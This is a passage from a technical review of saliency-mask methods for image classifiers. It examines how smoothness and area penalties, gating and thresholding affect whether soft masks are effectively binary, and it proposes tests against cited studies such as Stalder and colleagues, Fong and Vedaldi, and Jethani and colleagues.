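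|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the penalty sums squared differences between neighbouring mask values, a ramp from 0 to 1 in n equal steps adds 1/n, so widening an edge always reduces the penalty. Summing absolute differences instead makes the penalty depend only on the total rise, so it is the same for a sharp step as for a ten-pixel ramp. The absolute form therefore permits sharp edges but doesn't favour them.

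For a binary mask, the absolute form measures the length of the outline. It compares only horizontal and vertical neighbours, so a disc ten pixels across has a value of 40, the same as a square ten pixels wide. A gap 15 pixels deep between a dog's legs adds 30. A heavy penalty can therefore make the network fill the gap even if the classifier doesn't use the background there.

Dabkowski and Gal's network also softens its masks by producing them at a quarter of the picture's width and height, then enlarging them by interpolation. The interpolation turns even a jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring values into a ramp about four pixels wide.

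The squared form doesn't always produce blurry masks, since its effect depends on its weight in the objective. Stalder and colleagues described the masks from their adapted Dabkowski–Gal method as sharp for VGG-16, but their supplement says the masks for ResNet-50 are not sharp.

### Controlling the area by sorting

The usual area penalty is the mean of the mask values. It can't distinguish 20 pixels at 1 from 40 pixels at 0.5. Fong and colleagues replaced it with a constraint that can:

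1. Choose a target area a, as a share of the picture.
2. Sort all the mask values from lowest to highest.
3. Write a template of the same length that has zeros first and then a share a of ones.
4. Add up the squared differences between the sorted values and the template.

For 100 pixels and a target area of 0.2, a mask with 20 ones and 80 zeros matches the template and has no penalty. A mask with 40 values of 0.5 and 60 zeros has a penalty of 10, because 40 positions differ from the template by 0.5 and each adds the square of that difference, 0.25. Only a binary mask of exactly the right size has no penalty, so the area constraint also pushes values to 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues give the constraint a weight of 300 and double it twice during the 1,600 optimisation steps. They compute masks for six areas between 5% and 80% of the picture and keep the smallest one that preserves the original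 class score.

In practice, a mask's area doesn't exactly match the requested area. Byra and Skibbe use the same constraint, but they train one small network per picture to output a mask for any requested area in a set range. They report that their masks follow the requested area more consistently than masks from Fong and colleagues' method do.

A fixed area suits a method that can try several sizes for each picture. A mask network has to handle small birds and large trains in a single pass, so Stalder and colleagues set a minimum area a and a maximum area b. They sort the values of each labelled class's mask from highest to lowest. To get the penalty, they add up how far the values in the top fraction a fall below 1 and how far the values ranked below the top fraction b rise above 0, then divide the total by the number of pixels.

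The paper gives no values for the two limits. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, for example, a mask of 100 pixels has five values that should be 1 and 70 that should be 0.

| Mask | Mean value | Penalty on ranks 1–5 | Penalty on ranks 31–100 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 1, 80 at 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 at 1, 25 at 0.6, 70 at 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 at 0.5, 60 at 0 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
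| 100 at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 40 at 1, 60 at 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This penalty doesn't depend on the values ranked 6 to 30. Stalder and colleagues also penalise the mean value, which includes these pixels, but the first two masks have the same mean. The area terms are therefore equal for the binary mask and the one with 25 grey pixels.

Stalder and colleagues are partly right that the sorted-value term, used together with the smoothness penalty, "favors masks with sharp transitions between 0 and 1". The term penalises masks that are grey all over and pushes every mask to contain both ones and zeros, but it still allows a gradual slope between them. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a disc covering 5% of the area has a radius of about 28 pixels, and one covering 30% has a radius of about 69. The mask could fall slowly from 1 to 0 across the 41 pixels between the two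 circles without being penalised by the sorted-value term. The absolute form of total variation wouldn't penalise the width of the slope either.

Total variation can even be slightly lower for the greyer mask. Suppose the 20 ones in the first row of the table form a block of 4 by 5 pixels. The mask's total variation is then 18, before dividing by the number of pixels. Suppose also that the 30 non-zero pixels in the second row form a block of 5 by 6, with the five ones packed together in the middle. The outer edge contributes 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 and the inner edge 0.4 × 10 = 4, for a total of 17.2.

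The sharpness is probably due more to how the classifier responds to the complement, the part of the image the mask hides. If the mask is 0.6 over a dog, the complement still contains the dog at 40% of its brightness, and the objective penalises any evidence left there. Raising the mask towards 1 removes the faint dog from the complement, while the area penalty pushes the mask towards 0 over the background. Stalder and colleagues credit the area constraints and the penalty on the complement together for their tight masks. They report no training runs with either term removed, so how much each contributes is unknown.

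### When thresholding a soft solution is safe

In some image segmentation problems, a soft solution can be thresholded with a mathematical guarantee. Chan, Esedoḡlu and Nikolova (2004), in *Algorithms for Finding Global Minimizers of Image Segmentation and Denoising Models*, consider a model that divides a picture into two regions and approximates each with a single brightness. The cost is the length of the boundary plus a weighted sum of squared brightness errors. With the two brightnesses c₁ and c₂ held fixed, a pixel of brightness f and mask value u contributes

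u(c₁ − f)² + (1 − u)(c₂ − f)²

This data term is linear in the mask value u, so equal changes in u change the term by equal amounts. If c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 0.2 and f = 0.7, the pixel contributes 0.01 inside the region (u = 1) and 0.25 outside it (u = 0). At u = 0.6, it contributes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.106.

One can think of a soft mask as a stack of binary masks, one for every threshold between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 0.6 is inside the region for 60% of the thresholds and outside for 40%, so its average cost over the stack is also 0.106. Similarly, the soft mask's absolute total variation equals the average outline length over the stack, measured by counting neighbouring pairs of pixels, as above. The total cost of the soft mask is therefore the average of the costs of its thresholded versions.

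Now suppose that no mask, soft or binary, has a lower loss than this soft mask. Then every thresholded version of it has at least this loss, and the average of their losses is equal to it. Almost all of them must therefore have exactly this loss, so thresholding at almost any level gives an optimal binary mask.

Linearity matters here because a squared error can make a soft value look better than its binary versions. The standard model for the related task of cleaning up the noisy outline of a binary shape uses the squared error (u − f)², where u is the cleaned value and f is the noisy one. Chan and colleagues replace it with |u − f|, which gives the same result whenever both values are binary. At f = 1 and u = 0.6, the absolute error is 0.4, which equals the average error of the binary versions in the stack, while the squared error is only 0.16.

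In one of their examples, gradient descent passed through images that were far from binary but ended at one so close to binary that thresholding was almost unnecessary. The theorem doesn't predict this, although they remark that it seems to hold in practice. Gradient descent can therefore produce a nearly binary result without any penalty on intermediate values.

Each of Stalder and colleagues' penalties, on total variation, mean area and sorted values, has the same value for a soft mask as its average over the binary masks in the stack, so none of the three penalises softness in itself. In the third row of the table above, for example, thresholds below 0.5 give a mask with 40 ones and a sorted-value penalty of 0.10, while thresholds above 0.5 give an empty mask and a penalty of 0.05. The average is 0.075, which is also the soft mask's penalty.

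The classifier's response doesn't meet the linear condition. Suppose it gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 at full brightness, 0.85 at half brightness and 0.05 on a black picture. A mask of 0.5 over the dog then scores 0.85. Half of its thresholded versions show the whole dog and half show nothing, so their average score is only 0.475. The soft mask keeps most of the full score while using half the area, which no thresholded version can do. The effect of one pixel can also depend on others. For example, an eye may count as evidence only when the muzzle is visible too. Thresholding even a perfectly optimised soft mask can therefore produce a poor binary one.

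### Limiting how fast a mask can change

Fong and colleagues don't penalise total variation. They build smoothness into the mask by optimising an auxiliary mask and passing it through a filter. An ordinary smoothing filter takes a weighted average of nearby values, which pulls a small region of ones well below 1. Their alternative, max-convolution, multiplies the nearby values by weights that decrease with distance and keeps the largest product:

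m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the auxiliary mask, k is the weight for each distance, and u and v are pixel positions. For example, the weights could be 1, 0.7 and 0.3 at distances of 0, 1 and 2 pixels, and 0 at greater distances.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
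| Max-convolution | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Fong and colleagues prove that the final mask is 1 wherever the auxiliary mask is 1, provided that the weight at distance 0 is 1. They also prove that if the weights change by at most K per pixel, the final mask also changes by at most K per pixel. In the example, no two neighbours differ by more than 0.4, so an edge needs at least three steps to go from 0 to 1.

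During optimisation, the method uses a softer version of the maximum, because the true maximum passes a gradient back to only one position at a time. The resulting mask has flat areas at or near 1 and 0, joined by a slope of limited steepness. This limit makes it harder for the optimisation to exploit fine patterns that fool the classifier, but also rules out a perfectly sharp edge. The sorted-value constraint favours a sharper edge, since every grey pixel on the slope departs from the template.

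### Pushing values to 0 or 1

A more direct approach is to penalise intermediate mask values. *EXP-CAM* does this by adding up m − m² over all pixels. The term is 0 when m is 0 or 1, peaks at 0.25 when m = 0.5, and is 0.09 when m = 0.9. It pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1, regardless of the classifier's output. Unlike the area and smoothness penalties of Stalder and colleagues, it is always higher for a soft mask than for its thresholded versions.

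The method also thresholds the mask and trains it with a straight-through estimator. The classifier receives the binary mask, but the gradient is computed as if thresholding left the values unchanged. This gradient is usable for training but inaccurate, because raising a value from 0.49 to 0.51 switches a pixel fully on, while the gradient reflects only a small change. The ablations in *EXP-CAM* vary the area and total variation penalties but not the binarisation penalty, so they don't show how much the binarisation penalty contributes.

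With Gumbel-Softmax gates, the network gives each pixel a probability of being in the mask. Each forward pass during training adds random noise to that probability's log-odds, divides the result by a temperature and applies a sigmoid. At a low temperature, almost every draw lands near 0 or 1. A pixel with a probability of 0.73 is close to 1 in about 73% of draws. Each draw still varies smoothly with the probability, so gradients can reach the network. A "hard" version rounds each draw to 0 or 1 and uses the straight-through estimator to compute gradients.

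Hard-concrete gates stretch the range of the random values below 0 and then clip negative values to 0, so some draws are exactly 0 and hide the input completely. De Cao and colleagues used these gates to find which words a language model needs. They checked the results on sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough for an exact search. With a separate set of gates for each sentence, training found an optimal subset 33% of the time. REINFORCE, which learns from the scores of randomly sampled masks, did so 9% of the time. Nobody can run this check on full-size pictures, and there is little reason to expect a better result on them because they have far more possible masks.

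Even an optimal binary mask can leave out much of what a model uses, as with the seal's face. De Cao and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. The model had to count both digits, but an exact search for the optimal mask kept only a single 8.

A saliency mask can still be continuous when it is trained with discrete gates. De Cao and colleagues report the probability that each gate is open. Stalder and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues also present the learned probabilities as their saliency mask.

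### Whether discrete masks work better

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared soft and discrete masks. They trained mask networks on ImageNet with ResNet-50 classifiers and made the discrete masks with Gumbel-Softmax, testing its soft and hard versions at four temperatures. In one set of experiments, they used a fixed classifier. In the other, they kept training the classifier on masked images and used a pool of its earlier versions, so those masks don't explain any single classifier.

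The table shows the results when the same inpainting network filled in the hidden parts. Localisation error is the percentage of pictures in which a box drawn around the mask does not match the labelled box closely enough. F1 measures how well the two boxes overlap, and pixel average precision compares the mask with the object's true pixels.

| Score | Fixed classifier, soft | Fixed classifier, discrete | Classifier pool, soft | Classifier pool, discrete |
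|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 39.4 | 42.9 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| F1 (higher is better) | 55.7 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| Pixel average precision (higher is better) | 52.60 | 40.98 | 56.88 | 49.23 |

Phang and colleagues conclude that discrete masks bring no major improvement in localisation. Most of the scores are worse, and the only exception is the F1 for the fixed classifier. However, these scores are unlikely to show an advantage for discrete masks. Phang and colleagues threshold every mask at its average value before drawing the box, so even a soft mask is binary when they score it. Pixel average precision is calculated over many thresholds and can be higher for a mask that ranks the pixels usefully, which a binary mask doesn't do.

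Their soft masks also had little to gain from discrete gates, because in most of their models the majority of mask values were already close to 0 or 1. They trained these masks without Stalder and colleagues' sorted-value term and with the squared form of total variation, which penalizes wide edges less than sharp ones. Mostly binary values therefore require neither the sorted-value term nor the absolute form of total variation.

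A histogram of mask values reveals little about how sharp the edge is, though. If a square region of 100 by 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture is surrounded by a ramp ten pixels wide, the ramp contains 4,400 pixels, less than 9% of the picture. More than 91% of the mask values are therefore exactly 0 or 1, even though the edge is blurred.

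## Testing whether a sharp mask can be treated as binary

A soft mask is effectively binary if thresholding it changes neither the region shown nor the classifier's response by much. The mask values are enough to check the region, but checking the response requires running the classifier on the image with the soft mask and again with the thresholded one.

### Measuring the mask

Four simple measures describe how close a mask is to binary:

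- **Grey share:** the share of pixels with a value between 0.1 and 0.9.
- **Mean greyness:** the average of 4m(1 − m) over all pixels. Each pixel contributes 0 when m is 0 or 1, 0.36 when m = 0.9 and 1 when m = 0.5.
- **Area:** the soft area, which is the mean mask value, compared with the area after thresholding at 0.5.
- **Overlap:** the IoU between the region above 0.1 and the region above 0.9.

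As an example, take a disc with a radius of 50 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The disc covers 15.7% of the picture. Suppose the mask is 1 inside it and 0 outside, with a straight ramp of width w centred on the outline. The pixels on the ramp form a ring with an area of

π(50 + w/2)² − π(50 − w/2)² = 100πw

The ring contains about 1,257 pixels (2.5% of the picture) for a 4-pixel ramp and about 9,425 pixels (19%) for a 30-pixel ramp.

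The mask value passes 0.1 at a distance of 50 + 0.4w from the centre and 0.9 at 50 − 0.4w. The overlap is therefore the squared ratio of the smaller distance to the larger, which is (48.4/51.6)² = 0.88 for the narrow ramp and (38/62)² = 0.38 for the wide one. With the narrow ramp, the choice of threshold hardly affects the region. With the wide ramp, the region above 0.1 is 2.7 times as large as the region above 0.9.

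The table adds two masks that have no ramp at all.

| Mask | Grey share | Mean greyness | Soft area | Area above 0.5 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with a 4-pixel ramp | 2.0% | 0.02 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| Disc with a 30-pixel ramp | 15.0% | 0.13 | 16.1% | 15.7% | 0.38 |
| Disc of 0.6 on a background of 0 | 15.7% | 0.15 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 0 |
| Disc of 1 on a background of 0.08 | 0% | 0.25 | 22.4% | 15.7% | 1 |

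No single column detects every problem. The wide ramp barely changes the area comparison, because the total it removes inside the outline nearly equals the total it adds outside. The area comparison does detect the disc of 0.6, whose soft area is far too small. The overlap for that disc is 0 because no pixel is above 0.9, yet any threshold below 0.6 gives the same region.

The last mask scores as perfectly binary on grey share and overlap. But its background lets through 8% of every pixel value, which shows up only in the mean greyness and the area. With a black filler, a background pixel with a brightness of 200 would have a brightness of 16 after masking. Most people would see black there, but the classifier still receives a faint copy of the whole scene.

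The size of the region matters too. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels and the same 4-pixel ramp has a ring that covers only 0.5% of the picture, a fifth of the figure for the larger disc. By that measure the smaller disc looks closer to binary, but its overlap is only 0.52. Dividing the ring's area by the length of the outline corrects for size, giving a width of 4 pixels for both discs. For a test set that contains both small birds and large trains, the average grey share is hard to interpret without the sizes of the regions.

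### Running the classifier on both versions

The classifier test can use the same thresholds for every picture:

1. Multiply the picture by the soft mask, run the classifier and record the class score.
2. Threshold the mask at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and record the score for each version.
3. Note the largest difference between the soft score and any of the nine others.
4. Repeat the steps with the complement of each mask, which shows what the mask hides.

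If a mask's value over an object is slightly below 1, a faint copy of the object remains in the complement, where it should be absent. Thresholding removes this copy. A soft mask and its thresholded version can therefore give similar results in the preservation test but different results in the deletion test.

A similar sweep exists for graph networks, which classify networks of linked nodes instead of pictures. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) turn each soft mask over nodes into 99 binary masks, using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They subtract the score for each binary mask from the score for the whole graph and average the differences, then repeat this with the masks' complements.

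Longa and colleagues designed their method to grade explanations, and two of its steps make it unsuitable for testing whether a mask is effectively binary. They average results over thresholds, which can hide large changes from one threshold to the next. Before that, they rescale each mask so that its values run from 0 to 1. This makes masks from different methods comparable, but it would make a mask with values of only 0.4 and 0.6 perfectly binary. The test should use the mask network's original output values.

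The threshold matters more for some methods than for others. When Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around objects from saliency maps, they searched for the best threshold for each method on a separate set of images. With the maps rescaled to between 0 and 1, the best threshold was 0.10 for their own masks and 0.30 for Grad-CAM. An effectively binary mask would not need this search, because almost any threshold would produce the same box.

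### What a classifier can read in grey values

A mask can look nearly binary while its intermediate values still affect the classifier. Stalder and colleagues provide some evidence of how well a classifier works with such values, because the baselines for their saliency metric include a uniform mask of 0.5. This mask halves every pixel value in the image, so it doesn't single out any region.

The metric adds an area term to a confidence term, and lower scores are better. Changing the mask from 1 everywhere to 0.5 everywhere changes the area term by log 0.5, or about −0.69. Any other change in the score comes from the classifier.

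| Data and classifier | All 1 | All 0.5 | Change | Part due to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC-2007, VGG-16 | 0.15 | −0.53 | −0.68 | 0.01 |
| VOC-2007, ResNet-50 | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| COCO-2014, VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.03 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| COCO-2014, ResNet-50 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.62 | 0.07 |

A mask value of 0.5 does not remove half the evidence for either classifier. VGG-16 recognises the half-strength pictures about as well as the originals, so nearly all the improvement comes from the area term. ResNet-50 is somewhat more sensitive, and its typical probability for the labelled classes falls by 7% to 9%.

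Thresholding this mask gives either the whole picture or nothing, depending on which side of 0.5 the threshold falls. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, the saliency score moves from −0.53 to 0.15 for the whole picture or to −0.85 for the empty mask. Lower is better, so the empty mask gets the better score, and a good score after thresholding doesn't show that the thresholded mask still works. The test has to compare the classifier's probabilities directly.

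The uniform mask is easy to recognise as grey, but much smaller departures from 0 and 1 can also strongly affect the classifier's output. For example, a barely perceptible mask from Dabkowski and Gal stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

Such small changes can have a large effect when they are coordinated. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values, and dimming any pixel very slightly moves the classifier's score by 0.01, up for half of the pixels and down for the rest. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a mask that dims a random half typically moves the score by about 1.6, because most of the changes cancel. A mask that dims only the pixels whose dimming lowers the score reduces it by 251. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an optimiser that follows their gradients can find coordinated patterns of this kind.

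If the values in such a mask lie between 0.97 and 1, the grey share is 0, the overlap is 1 and the mean greyness is at most 0.12, so the mask looks almost perfectly binary. Thresholding it at 0.9 or below sets every value to 1, which restores the original picture, including the cat. The classifier test would detect this change, which the mask measures miss.

The same problem could affect a mask that shows a clear region. If its values over a dog vary between 0.97 and 1, the variation may contribute to the classifier's score for "dog". A viewer couldn't see that variation and would credit the region alone.

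Fong and Vedaldi found more visible patterns when they left out their usual safeguards. One mask, optimised with a constant colour as the filler, put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of hiding the pole in the picture. Another, optimised with a constant colour, noise and blur together, added swirls along the rim of a cup, so using several fillers during optimisation doesn't rule out such patterns.

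One of their remedies was to shift the mask by up to three pixels at random during optimisation, so that it couldn't depend on exact alignment with the picture. Shifts can also be used to test the finished mask. Moving it by one or two pixels barely changes what a large region covers, but can misalign a fine pattern with the picture. If the score changes a lot, the classifier is probably responding to details of the mask that its outline doesn't show.

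### When a model learns to use the leak

Further evidence comes from vision transformers trained to work with masks, which Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) study in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches that exchange information. One stage of the system divides an object into parts, such as the head and wings of a bird. A second stage processes each part on its own, using a mask to block information from the rest of the object.

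They compared three kinds of mask. Hard masks block everything outside the part. Soft masks use the continuous values, so patches outside the part can still contribute weakly. Straight-through masks are hard when the model makes a prediction, but the training gradients come from the soft version.

On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part that most strongly predicted each medical finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. On photographs of birds and faces, they measured part specificity, which is how much better the correct part's features predict its attributes than other parts' features do. Higher values are better for all three scores.

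| Second stage | Overlap, X-rays | Part specificity, birds | Part specificity, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Hard masks | 0.56 | 0.052 | 0.163 |
| Straight-through masks | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Soft masks | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.167 |

In the X-ray experiment, the model with soft masks relied on the marked area only half as often as the model with hard masks, even though the training objective already included a term that favours nearly binary masks. The damage more likely comes from the information that soft masks let through when the model makes a prediction than from soft gradients during training, because the straight-through version also trains with soft gradients yet has the best score. Aniraj and colleagues instead conclude that even a minimal flow of gradients across the boundaries of a part makes the model exploit the leak.

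The effect is weaker on the other two datasets. Soft masks score a little below the other two kinds on birds and match the better of them on faces. The size of the leakage risk therefore depends on the data.

These masks also differ from the ones that Stalder and colleagues produce, because they control the exchange of information inside a transformer that trains along with them. The transformer can therefore learn to read faint signals, while the frozen classifier that Stalder and colleagues explain can't. However, their mask network trains on the classifier's responses, so it could learn to leave faint values wherever they help. An area penalty discourages this because every value above 0 adds to it, but a background of 0.02 adds only a little.

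### Edges that thresholding adds

Thresholding removes faint values, but it also makes the edge of the mask steeper. If the mask fades to a black filler over 4 pixels in an area with a brightness of 200, the brightness changes by 50 per pixel. After thresholding, it changes by 200 between two neighbouring pixels. The classifier may respond to this new contour, especially if it has the shape of a familiar object.

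*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) defines explanation artefacts as edges that appear in the masked picture but not in the original. These edges can form patterns that raise the score of a class even though the photograph contains no such shape. In one example, a mask optimised for a photograph of a barn, without any smoothness constraint, creates an artificial barn.

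To measure the problem, they run an edge detector on both pictures and calculate a hallucination score:

hallucination score = (edge pixels in the masked picture that are not edges in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

A score of 0.2 means the new edges amount to 20% of the edges in the photograph. Kolek and colleagues calculated the score for 500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18 classifier. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores, while the smooth masks from the Extremal Perturbations method had scores very close to zero.

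The unconstrained masks also did best on one of Kolek and colleagues' measures of efficiency, which divides the share of the class probability that a mask keeps by the share of the image's information that it keeps. They still rejected these masks because of their hallucination scores. When a mask can introduce its own edges, then, a high class probability from a small amount of the image is weak evidence that the mask shows what the classifier relies on.

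They didn't test masks like those of Stalder and colleagues, which show a connected region with a sharp border. The scores for unconstrained masks probably overstate the problem for such masks, since a connected region adds edges only along its outline. The disc with a radius of 50 has an outline of about 314 pixels. If the photograph contains 5,000 edge pixels and none of them lie on the outline, the hallucination score is about 0.06. In a hazy seascape with only 1,000 edge pixels, the same disc scores about 0.31.

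A mask that follows an object's outline exactly would score close to zero, because the photograph already has an edge there. That edge can still cause problems if the mask makes it much stronger. For example, a grey cat on a grey sofa has a faint outline in the photograph, but a very strong one when the sofa is masked to black. The score would miss this change because it measures only whether an edge is new.

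Smoothing the mask reduces the problem, but Kolek and colleagues point out that a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern that matters to the classifier from an irrelevant pattern next to it. They instead mask the coefficients of a shearlet transform, which represents a picture as a combination of edges and smooth areas at different scales and angles. They prove that this can't create new edges in an idealised picture with unlimited resolution, and in practice the scores were only moderately higher than those for smooth masks. However, the resulting explanation is a sketch of selected edges and textures, so it no longer marks a region of pixels.

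Thresholding a soft mask adds a contour, which makes the two versions' scores harder to compare. If the score rises after thresholding, the classifier may be responding to the new outline. If it falls, the sharp border may be disrupting the classification, or the soft version's score may have depended on faint mask values that thresholding removed. Repeating the comparison with a blurred filler, which weakens the contour, helps to distinguish these explanations. Another test is to fill the inside of the thresholded mask with a single colour and run the classifier on this silhouette. If a blank cat shape gets a high score for "cat", the outline alone provides evidence for that class.

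### Simplifying the mask before testing it

Fong and Vedaldi addressed several of these problems together by testing whether their masks marked the right region or depended on details that happened to fool the classifier. They blurred each mask further to remove fine patterns, then thresholded it at 20 levels from 0 to 0.95. They applied the simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of three fillers (a constant colour, noise and blur) and ran the GoogLeNet classifier on the results.

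To compare pictures with different starting scores, they normalised the class probability:

normalised score = (p − p₀) / (p₀ − p_b)

Here p is the probability for the edited picture, p₀ for the original and p_b for a fully blurred copy. The normalised score is 0 when the edit has no effect and −1 when it lowers the probability as much as blurring the whole picture. For instance, if the probability is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the blurred copy and 0.3 for the edited picture, the score is −0.75.

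The score fell quickly as the threshold rose, with all three fillers. Fong and Vedaldi optimise their masks with blur alone by default, so success with noise and a constant colour is good evidence that the masks don't depend on one way of hiding pixels. The masks also still worked after the extra blur and the thresholding, so they are unlikely to depend on a fine adversarial pattern.

The result is less informative about location without shifted masks as controls. In these masks a value of 1 keeps a pixel, so raising the threshold removes more of the image, which would lower the score with almost any mask.

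The check also doesn't establish that the masks are effectively binary. Fong and Vedaldi's masks start from a coarse grid and have broad, smooth edges, and thresholding them between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part that the learned mask had identified. The thresholded masks work, but their areas and effects differ with the threshold. To test the binary claim with this check, one would skip the extra blur, include the original soft mask's score, and look for a range of thresholds over which the score stays level.

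### The evidence for "effectively binary"

Stalder and colleagues give no measurements to support this claim in the paper or its supplement. They don't report a histogram of mask values, the share of intermediate values or the overlap between masks thresholded at different values. They also don't compare the classifier's scores for soft and thresholded masks. Their evidence is the example masks in their figures, most of which have sharp edges. But the figures use a blue-to-red colour scale, on which a background of 0.05 is hard to tell from one of 0.

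Their test of right and wrong masks comes closest to measuring how much the score depends on the threshold, because it thresholds every mask at nine levels. But they report only averages over those levels, so readers can't see how the score changes from one level to another.

The supplement also gives the average value of individual masks, which Stalder and colleagues use to rank the classes in a picture. This average equals the fraction of the picture covered if the mask is binary, but for a soft mask, 0.10 could mean a tenth of the picture at full strength or a fifth at half strength. Reporting the thresholded area next to each average would have separated these cases. The paper's segmentation scores, which compare the masks with the true object outlines, also use the continuous values, so there is no comparison with thresholded masks there either.

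Stalder and colleagues also want their masks to mark regions of "lower (but still significant) importance", which complicates the claim that the masks are effectively binary. If these regions get lower mask values, the masks aren't effectively binary, and thresholding would remove information. If they get values near 1, the masks may be effectively binary but can't show which regions matter more. The example masks fit the second possibility better, although the paper doesn't settle the question.

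The claim may also hold for some classifiers and datasets and fail for others. Stalder and colleagues observe that masks for ResNet-50 tend to have slightly more artefacts and spurious activations than those for VGG-16. With ResNet-50 on COCO-2014, the mask sometimes has an active area at the top of the picture in images with the class "person". A result for VGG-16 on VOC-2007 would therefore not cover all four combinations of classifier and dataset.

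Justifying the phrase would take measurements on unseen pictures for each classifier and dataset:

- The overlap between the regions above 0.1 and 0.9 should be high for nearly all pictures, including those with small objects.
- The soft area should be close to the thresholded area, and the mean greyness should be low.
- The classifier's score should stay nearly the same when thresholded masks replace the soft ones, at every threshold in a stated range.
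- The score for the complement should also stay nearly the same.
- These results should hold with black and with at least one other filler.

There is no standard tolerance for "nearly the same", so researchers have to state their own before looking at the results. For example, they might require an overlap of at least 0.85 and a change of at most 0.05 in the class probability for 95% of pictures. The disc with a radius of 50 and a 4-pixel ramp would meet this overlap requirement, but the one with a radius of 10 and the same ramp would not. A uniform requirement is therefore much stricter for small objects, so results grouped by object size would be more informative.

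Stalder and colleagues have published their code, and these tests need no new training method or human labelling. They also need only modest compute, since the masks take seconds to produce and each picture needs about 20 classifier runs per filler.

If the masks passed the mask measures but failed the classifier test, one could still draw them as clear regions, but scores obtained with the soft masks would not apply to those regions. Preservation or deletion would have to be run separately on the binary masks. If the masks passed the classifier test but had a low overlap, the pixels with mask values between the two thresholds would not affect the classifier's output, so the position of the drawn edge would depend on the threshold rather than on what the classifier relies on.

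## Checking that the mask depends on the classifier

The classifier influences a mask network's masks only during training, when it steers the network towards some regions and away from others. If that influence was weak, the masks may reflect what the mask network has learned about objects and little about the classifier.

Stalder and colleagues used DeepLabV3 as their mask network, a common design for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class of object. They trained it from scratch so that it couldn't use anything learned from a segmentation dataset. But it still learns from labelled pictures, which may be enough for it to learn what a cat looks like. If the classifier uses only cats' heads, a mask over the whole cat will still pass the preservation and deletion tests because it includes the head, and its only drawback will be the extra area.

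The position or shape of a mask can also reveal the class, so a model that receives the masked image can predict the class without using the visible pixels.

### Masks that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor names the class from the result. The training objective rewards correct predictions and favours keeping few pixels. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the two networks can satisfy it as follows:

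1. During training, each digit comes to have its own pixel position.
2. The selector receives the whole picture and works out that it shows a 7.
3. It keeps only the pixel whose position stands for 7 and hides the other 783.
4. The predictor outputs "7" because the pixel at that position is visible, whatever its brightness.

The selector can learn this code without anyone designing it, because the training objective favours it. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution keeps at most one pixel. The proof assumes that the predictor can distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones. If the selector keeps up to two of the 784 pixels, it can choose among 307,721 patterns, so it can also encode how uncertain the label is.

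This happens in practice too. A method called L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from one pixel per picture, compared with 97.8% for a model that received whole pictures.

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on pictures in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, its pattern carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixel values. They then run the evaluator on the pictures the selector has masked.

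| Method | How the predictor learns | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | With the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | With the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | With the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to the level of guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, has an advantage in this test because its predictor learns in the same way as the evaluator. BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the two networks together, so the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem.

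However, the evaluator was never trained on pictures with only one visible pixel, because random hiding leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. This hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel can't distinguish ten digits anyway. It matters more for masks that show a single connected region, which random hiding never produces. An evaluator for such masks should be trained on connected regions chosen without regard to the picture, such as masks taken at random from other pictures.

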